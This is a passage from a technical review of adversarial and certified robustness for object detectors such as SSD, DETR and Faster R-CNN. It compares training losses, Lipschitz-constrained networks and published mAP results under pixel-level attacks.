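The sum still gives a loose bound on the number of failures. With three objects each predicted at a probability of 0.95, 97 "no object" predictions at 0.99 and perfect boxes, C is 1.13 and the inequality allows one failure, although there is none. Comparing each of the 100 class terms with ln 2 separately avoids this problem. DETR's actual training loss also gives the "no object" terms a tenth of the normal weight, so a false box may add as little as 0.07.

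The main difficulty for DETR is finding a tight upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the bounds must be carried through the attention layers. Lébé and colleagues excluded transformer detectors from their work on limiting how fast a network's output can change with its input, because doing this for self-attention is still an open problem.

### Certified training for detectors

In 2024, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues described certified training for object detection as an open question. They had derived exact IoU bounds for networks that output a single box, and they proposed using these bounds in training to balance a good IoU on the training images against a guaranteed minimum IoU when the images are perturbed.

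For a network with four outputs, this would give an inequality as useful as the one for classifiers. The worst-case loss is 1 minus the lowest IoU that the coordinate bounds allow. In the earlier example of edges uncertain by 10 pixels, it is 0.36 for the 100-pixel square and 0.89 for the 30-pixel one. A value of 0.5 or less certifies that the IoU is at least 0.5, and training would reduce the 0.89.

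The lowest IoU stays at 0 as long as the intervals let the box's left edge reach its right edge, so the gradient is zero and can't guide training. This would be common at the start, when the bounds are loosest. Developers usually train classifiers with IBP by starting with a tiny perturbation budget and gradually increasing it, and the same schedule might help here.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues certified no boxes when they used plain intervals throughout. They had trained the network in the ordinary way, which does nothing to keep intervals narrow, so the result isn't strong evidence against certified training. But a certified loss for SSD would need the worst case of each class term and each box term, for thousands of anchors at once.

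Lébé and colleagues constrain the network itself instead of adding bounds to the loss. A network has Lipschitz constant L if a perturbation of norm ε can move its output by at most L·ε. In a classifier with L = 1, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2·ε, so a gap of 1 is safe against perturbations with a norm below 0.71. In their SSD, they leave one pooling layer with a constant of 3 unchanged. If the whole network had a constant of 3, the same gap would be safe only against perturbations with a norm below 0.24.

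The loss determines how large a gap the training aims for. Lébé and colleagues replace the usual cross-entropy with

(1/τ)·CE(τ·f(x), y),

where f(x) holds the class scores and τ is a temperature they choose. With two classes and a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 at τ = 1, so training still has a reason to widen the gap. At τ = 10 the loss is about 0.000005, and training has almost none. A higher τ therefore gives better accuracy and less robustness. It also changes the meaning of the loss value, since an error at τ = 10 implies a loss of only 0.069.

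The temperature applies only to the class term. The box head is unconstrained because it is still unclear how well such networks can learn regression. Even if someone derived certificates from this design, the certificates would cover the scores but not the box positions.

*Towards certified object detectors* (Nirala and Sarkar, 2025) is about runway detection with YOLO. Brückner and colleagues class its method as a verifier based on "branch-free IBP", which probably means interval bounds without splitting the problem into cases. They say that it was tested on toy models and doesn't support the anchors, box transformations and multi-scale outputs of full SSD and YOLO detectors. Their description is brief, comes from a competitor and doesn't mention training. It doesn't justify crediting the paper with a certificate for a full YOLO detector, or with a training loss that produces one.

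Brückner and colleagues themselves trained their SSD with its ordinary loss in 2026 and verified it afterwards.

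## What adversarial training of detectors has shown

Researchers have adapted adversarial training to detectors since 2019. It gives no certificate, but it gives some evidence of how much the choice of loss matters. Developers have to choose a loss to generate the attacked images, so they can compare detectors trained with different losses.

### One perturbation for two losses

Adversarial training looks for network weights θ that keep the loss low on the worst permitted version of each training image:

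min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where f_θ is the detector, x an image, δ the perturbation and y the true boxes and labels. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. For a detector, L is the sum of a class loss L_cls and a box loss L_loc.

The perturbation that most increases the sum of the class loss and the box loss may not be the worst for either loss. Take an image with two pixel values, each of which the attacker can raise or lower by one unit. Raising the first value adds 3 to the class loss and subtracts 1 from the box loss. Raising the second adds 1 to the class loss and subtracts 2 from the box loss. Lowering a value has the opposite effect.

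| Loss the attacker maximises | First value | Second value | Change in L_cls | Change in L_loc | Change in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_cls | +1 | +1 | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| L_loc | −1 | −1 | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| the sum | +1 | −1 | +2 | +1 | +3 |

The attack on the sum of the class and box losses achieves half of the possible rise in the class loss and a third of the possible rise in the box loss. Training a detector only on such images leaves out the worst misclassification and the worst displacement that the budget allows.

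### Choosing between two attacks

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, measured how the class and box losses interact in an ordinary SSD. They attacked one loss at a time, changing each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels, and examined the predictions before NMS for anchors that overlapped an object well. Each attack lowered both the accuracy of the labels and the average IoU of the boxes. The class and box heads share backbone features, so a perturbation that corrupts those features affects both outputs.

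The gradients of the two losses were only partly aligned. Zhang and Wang therefore train on whichever single-loss attack raises the total loss more, a rule that Chen, Xie and colleagues later adopted. The table compares this multi-task training with simpler choices on PASCAL VOC, again with a budget of 8 levels. The figures are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Attack used in training | Clean images | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack | DAG |
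|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| class loss | 46.7% | 21.8% | 32.2% | 28.0% |
| box loss | 51.9% | 23.7% | 26.5% | 17.2% |
| sum of the two | 38.7% | 18.3% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| multi-task | 48.0% | 29.1% | 31.9% | 28.5% |

Training against one attack didn't give the best protection against that attack. Under box-loss attacks, the detector trained on class-loss attacks scored 32.2%, while the one trained on box-loss attacks scored 26.5%. Training on attacks against the sum of the two losses is the most direct extension of adversarial training from classifiers, but it gave the lowest accuracy on clean images and the least protection against class-loss attacks among the four trained defences.

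Zhang and Wang attribute the weak result for the sum to conflicting gradients. But an attacker who could search the whole budget perfectly would find a total loss at least as high as that of either single-task attack. In the two-pixel example, the multi-task rule would choose the class-loss attack, which raises the sum by 1 instead of 3. Any advantage of the rule must therefore come from imperfect search, or from some benefit of the single-task images that the total loss doesn't capture. Imperfect search is plausible because their training attack takes a single large step, over which the gradient can change a lot.

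Multi-task training reduced mAP on clean VOC images by 24 percentage points. On COCO, it reduced SSD's clean mAP from 39.8% to 27.8% but raised its mAP from 2.8% to 16.5% under the attack that Li, Tian and colleagues had designed for proposal networks. Small objects remained a common cause of failure.

### Capping and balancing the losses

Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, identified a different problem with the summed loss. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one object can dominate the sum. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5, and an attacker can either lower a dog's class probability from 0.2% to 0.02% or lower a cat's from 95% to 45%. The first change adds 2.3 to the loss, although the detector had already missed the dog. The second adds only 0.75 but makes the detector miss the cat.

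To prevent this, they cap each loss at β. With β = 6, the class loss stops rising once the probability falls below about 0.25%, so the attacker gains nothing more by attacking the dog and turns to the cat. They first tested caps on the whole class loss and the whole box loss, then applied them to individual objects. The results below are for SSD on VOC, with a budget of 8 levels. The class-wise attack, explained below, gives each class equal weight.

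| Cap on class loss | Cap on box loss | Clean images | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 46.9% | 17.3% | 31.0% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 53.5% | 19.1% | 29.7% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 52.9% | 22.6% | 30.2% | 14.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 47.9% | 20.3% | 33.7% | 17.8% |
| 6 | 6 | 43.0% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 19.7% |
| 8 | 8 | 34.3% | 20.4% | 33.1% | 18.9% |

Caps of 2 and 6 did best against class-loss attacks, 4 and 2 against box-loss attacks, and 6 and 6 against class-wise attacks. Some of the gaps between settings are well under one percentage point and could be chance. mAP on clean images varied much more, from 34.3% to 53.5%, although only the caps changed.

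A class with many matched anchors can also dominate the sum. If a bus has 40 matched anchors and a bottle has two, the bottle contributes less than 5% of the terms. The class-wise loss averages within each class first and then across the C classes in the image:

L = (1/C)·Σ_c (1/n_c)·Σ_j (l_cls + l_loc),

where n_c is the number of matched anchors for class c and the inner sum runs over those anchors. The bus and the bottle now count equally. In the published algorithm, this loss determines only the perturbation, and the weights still follow the ordinary detection loss.

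On VOC, class-wise training gave a mAP of 51.3% on clean images, 22.4% under class-loss attacks and 36.7% under box-loss attacks. Capping each object's loss without balancing the classes did slightly better, at 51.8%, 22.9% and 37.2%. On COCO, class-wise training did better, with 23.7% on clean images, 14.2% under class-loss attacks and 15.5% under box-loss attacks, compared with 21.1%, 10.0% and 14.0% without balancing. Chen, Kung and Chen attribute the difference to VOC images usually containing fewer classes, which leaves less to balance.

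Even with balancing, the protection was uneven. Under the class-wise attack on VOC, the class-wise trained detector had an AP of 43.5% for cars and 3.3% for cows. Without balancing, the figures were 42.5% and 5.8%. A detector can therefore have an mAP of about 20% under attack and still almost never find objects of a particular class.

### Learning from clean and attacked images

All these methods reduced accuracy on clean images. In 2021, Chen, Xie and colleagues introduced Det-AdvProp, which uses attacked images mainly to raise that accuracy. They select each attacked image by the multi-task rule, but also train on the clean version. Batch normalization layers rescale the network's features using their mean and variance, which differ between clean and attacked images, so they keep separate statistics for each. After training, the developer discards the statistics for attacked images, so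 the detector runs as fast as before.

With a budget of one level, the method raised the full COCO score of EfficientDet-D3, a one-stage detector, from 46.8% to 47.6%. On images with natural corruptions such as noise, snow and JPEG compression, the score rose from 28.8% to 30.8%. Chen, Xie and colleagues report no mAP under adversarial attack, so these figures don't show whether the detector would withstand one.

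The comparisons help show how much the attack loss mattered. Attacking the summed loss while keeping the rest of the method gave EfficientDet-D3 a score of 47.1% on clean images and 30.4% on corrupted ones, close to the full method. Zhang and Wang's adversarial training, with the same one-level budget, gave 45.3% and 29.9%. On clean images, the choice of attack loss changed the score by 0.5 percentage points, while adding clean images to training and using separate statistics changed it by 2.3.

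In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) tested whether training on clean images conflicts with training on attacked ones. They took an SSD that had already had multi-task training, trained it a little more on a batch of clean images and measured the loss on a separate batch of attacked images. The loss rose for most of the attacked images. Training on attacked images also raised the loss on most clean images, and by more. Further training on clean images lowered the loss on other clean images, as expected.

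Their detector, RobustDet, tries to avoid the conflict by using different filters for the two kinds of image. A small network, the discriminator, examines each image and outputs weights π₁, …, π_M, and each convolutional layer then uses the mixture

θ = Σᵢ πᵢ·θᵢ

of M sets of filters θᵢ. An extra loss term trains the discriminator to give clean and attacked images clearly different weights. One version also has to reconstruct the clean image from its internal features, which should remove traces of the perturbation.

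RobustDet's reported results were far better than those of earlier defences. On VOC, it scored 75.4% on clean images (only 2.1 percentage points below an ordinary SSD), 41.5% under class-loss attacks and 45.2% under box-loss attacks. On COCO, it scored 36.7%, 20.6% and 19.4% respectively. The VOC result for class-loss attacks did not hold under a stronger test.

### The same defences under a stronger attack

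Li, Chen and Hu repeated the evaluation with smaller attack steps in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023; journal version 2025). Earlier tests had used steps as large as the whole budget. With a budget and step size of 8 levels, an attack that starts from the original image can only leave each value 8 levels higher, 8 lower or unchanged. Steps of 2 levels can also reach values in between.

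The smaller steps reduced RobustDet's score under class-loss attacks from the reported 41.5% to 0.7%, slightly below that of an undefended SSD, in a test that used the released code and weights and the same budget. Li, Chen and Hu found that the discriminator recognised only large perturbations, so an attack could get past it with several small updates. Dong and colleagues had missed this weakness because they varied only the number of attack steps, from 1 to 20, and their detector appeared robust throughout.

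The re-test also compared the training losses under equal conditions. The next table gives mAP on VOC at an IoU threshold of 0.5. "Summed" means ordinary adversarial training on the sum of the class and box losses. The detectors in the last three rows start from a robust backbone, meaning one already adversarially trained to classify ImageNet images.

| Training | SSD: clean | SSD: class-loss attack | SSD: box-loss attack | Faster R-CNN: clean | Faster R-CNN: class-loss attack | Faster R-CNN: box-loss attack |
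|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 76.2% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 80.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| RobustDet | 75.4% | 0.7% | 3.9% | – | – | – |
| summed | 54.8% | 20.7% | 37.7% | 58.5% | 19.0% | 40.3% |
| multi-task | 55.3% | 19.6% | 38.1% | 60.0% | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| class-wise | 54.2% | 21.0% | 38.5% | 58.2% | 19.1% | 39.8% |
| summed, robust backbone | 58.2% | 25.2% | 44.8% | 69.7% | 32.2% | 51.8% |
| multi-task, robust backbone | 58.3% | 25.1% | 44.5% | 70.0% | 30.8% | 51.4% |
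| class-wise, robust backbone | 57.4% | 27.7% | 44.9% | 69.0% | 32.2% | 51.7% |

Zhang and Wang had found multi-task training almost 11 percentage points better than summed training against class-loss attacks. Li, Chen and Hu found it about one point worse on both detectors. The two studies used different attacks. Zhang and Wang also trained each detector from scratch, while Li, Chen and Hu began with one that had already learned to detect objects in clean images. It isn't clear which difference removed the advantage, but the large benefit found in 2019 does not seem to be a general property of the multi-task rule.

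Without a robust backbone, the choice among the three training losses changed Faster R-CNN's score under class-loss attacks by less than one point. The robust backbone and its training recipe added 13 points to that score with summed training, and 11 to the clean score. For SSD, the gains were 4.5 and 3.4 points. The recipe uses a different optimiser and a lower learning rate for the backbone, to preserve what it has already learned, so the table alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from the backbone.

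Li, Chen and Hu argue that adversarial training needs a lot of data, which classification datasets can supply but detection datasets usually can't. Chen, Xie and colleagues had been less hopeful about robust pre-training, because its benefits largely disappeared when they fine-tuned EfficientDet. The two findings are compatible, because Chen, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary images and measured robustness to natural corruptions, while Li, Chen and Hu continued the adversarial training during fine-tuning and tested against attacks.

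### Limiting the network's sensitivity

LipSSD, which Lébé and colleagues presented in July 2026, is a detector that does not need attacked images for training. They limit each layer's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the layer can magnify a change in its input. This keeps the whole network's constant low, because it is at most the product of the layers' constants. Ten layers that can each double a change could together magnify it 1,024 times, while ten layers with a constant of 1 cannot magnify it at all.

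For a convolution, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most it can stretch any input. Limiting only that value would allow the others to shrink, and the gradients needed for training would fade as they passed through many layers. LipSSD therefore keeps all the singular values close to 1. After scaling the matrix M down, the method repeatedly replaces it with

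(3/2)·M − (1/2)·M·Mᵀ·M.

Each step changes a singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999, while a value of 1 stays at 1. LipSSD also replaces the usual activation function with one that sorts small groups of values, because sorting rearranges values without changing their overall size. Most of its pooling layers return the square root of the sum of squares instead of the maximum.

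RoI pooling and proposal selection, neither of which SSD uses, would be difficult to include in such a design. The output of both can jump when the image barely changes, and a function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant.

LipSSD gives no useful limit on box positions, because its box head is unconstrained. Suppose a perturbation can change the features by at most 0.1. If the box head had a Lipschitz constant of 1, an offset could change by at most 0.1 of the anchor's width, but with a constant of 4 it could change by 0.4. A sideways shift of more than a third of an object's width brings a perfect box's IoU below 0.5. One could calculate the head's constant after training, but it might be too large to help, and a certificate would still have to cover NMS.

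LipSSD reduced the damage from attacks, especially on tasks with few classes. On LARD runway images, a class-loss attack with an ℓ2 budget of 1 reduced an ordinary SSD's mAP from 95.1% to 2.6%, and LipSSD's from 94.8% to 22.4%. At the resolution used, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, this budget allows a root-mean-square change of only about 0.14 of a brightness level. On KITTI driving images, the same attack with the same budget reduced the ordinary SSD's mAP from 79.8% to 22.9%, and LipSSD's from 76.8% to 65.3%.

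VOC was harder for LipSSD, whose clean mAP was 56.6%, against 78.7% for the ordinary SSD. A scaled version multiplies each convolution's output by a factor that depends on its numbers of inputs and outputs. This raises the Lipschitz constant but brings clean mAP up to 65.1%. Neither version could start from an existing pre-trained backbone, because ordinary weights don't satisfy the constraints. Lébé and colleagues suggest pre-training a constrained backbone on ImageNet, which would fit the findings of Li, Chen and Hu.

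### When the attack decides the ranking

Lébé and colleagues also combined the scaled version with multi-task adversarial training, using an ℓ2 budget of 1. They then tested the detectors on VOC with a budget of 5, which allows a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 levels on a 300 × 300 image. The detectors had trained on the class-loss and box-loss kinds of attack, but not on the other four.

| Attack | SSD, adversarial training | Scaled Lipschitz SSD | Scaled Lipschitz SSD, adversarial training |
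|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64.1% | 65.1% | 61.2% |
| class loss | 16.8% | 2.7% | 13.2% |
| box loss | 33.3% | 7.2% | 31.9% |
| DAG | 15.1% | 0.7% | 20.3% |
| TOG fabrication | 32.6% | 8.3% | 36.2% |
| TOG vanishing | 33.1% | 7.3% | 34.7% |
| TOG mislabelling | 38.4% | 13.6% | 53.7% |

At this budget, the Lipschitz-constrained detector had little protection without adversarial training. With adversarial training, it did worse than the ordinary detector on the two attacks used in training and better on the other four. The largest gap was on mislabelling, where the constrained detector scored 53.7% and the ordinary one 38.4%. Lébé and colleagues conclude that the two approaches complement each other and that combining them generalises better to unfamiliar attacks.

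The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. Averaged over the six attacks, the constrained detector scores 31.7% and the ordinary SSD 28.2%. But an attacker can choose the most damaging attack, and each detector's lowest score is the tightest available upper bound on its worst-case mAP. The ordinary SSD's lowest score is slightly higher, at 15.1% under DAG, compared with the constrained detector's 13.2% under the class-loss attack. A single new attack could reverse that order.

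The measured robustness of adversarially trained detectors varies with the loss that the attacker maximises. This does not show that every detection loss must be inadequate, because most of the comparisons changed only the loss used to find perturbations, which is the inner part of the min-max problem. Multi-task and class-wise training still adjust the weights to reduce the ordinary detection loss, with all its gaps.

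In one experiment that changed the training loss, Lébé and colleagues trained several scaled Lipschitz detectors with different temperatures in the class loss and left the box loss alone. Lower temperatures improved robustness even against attacks on the box loss. They suggest that the temperature affects the features in the shared backbone, which would also explain why attacks on one task harm the other. This result is a reason to test losses that correspond more closely to detection failures, such as one that penalises the worst-protected object in each image instead of the average.
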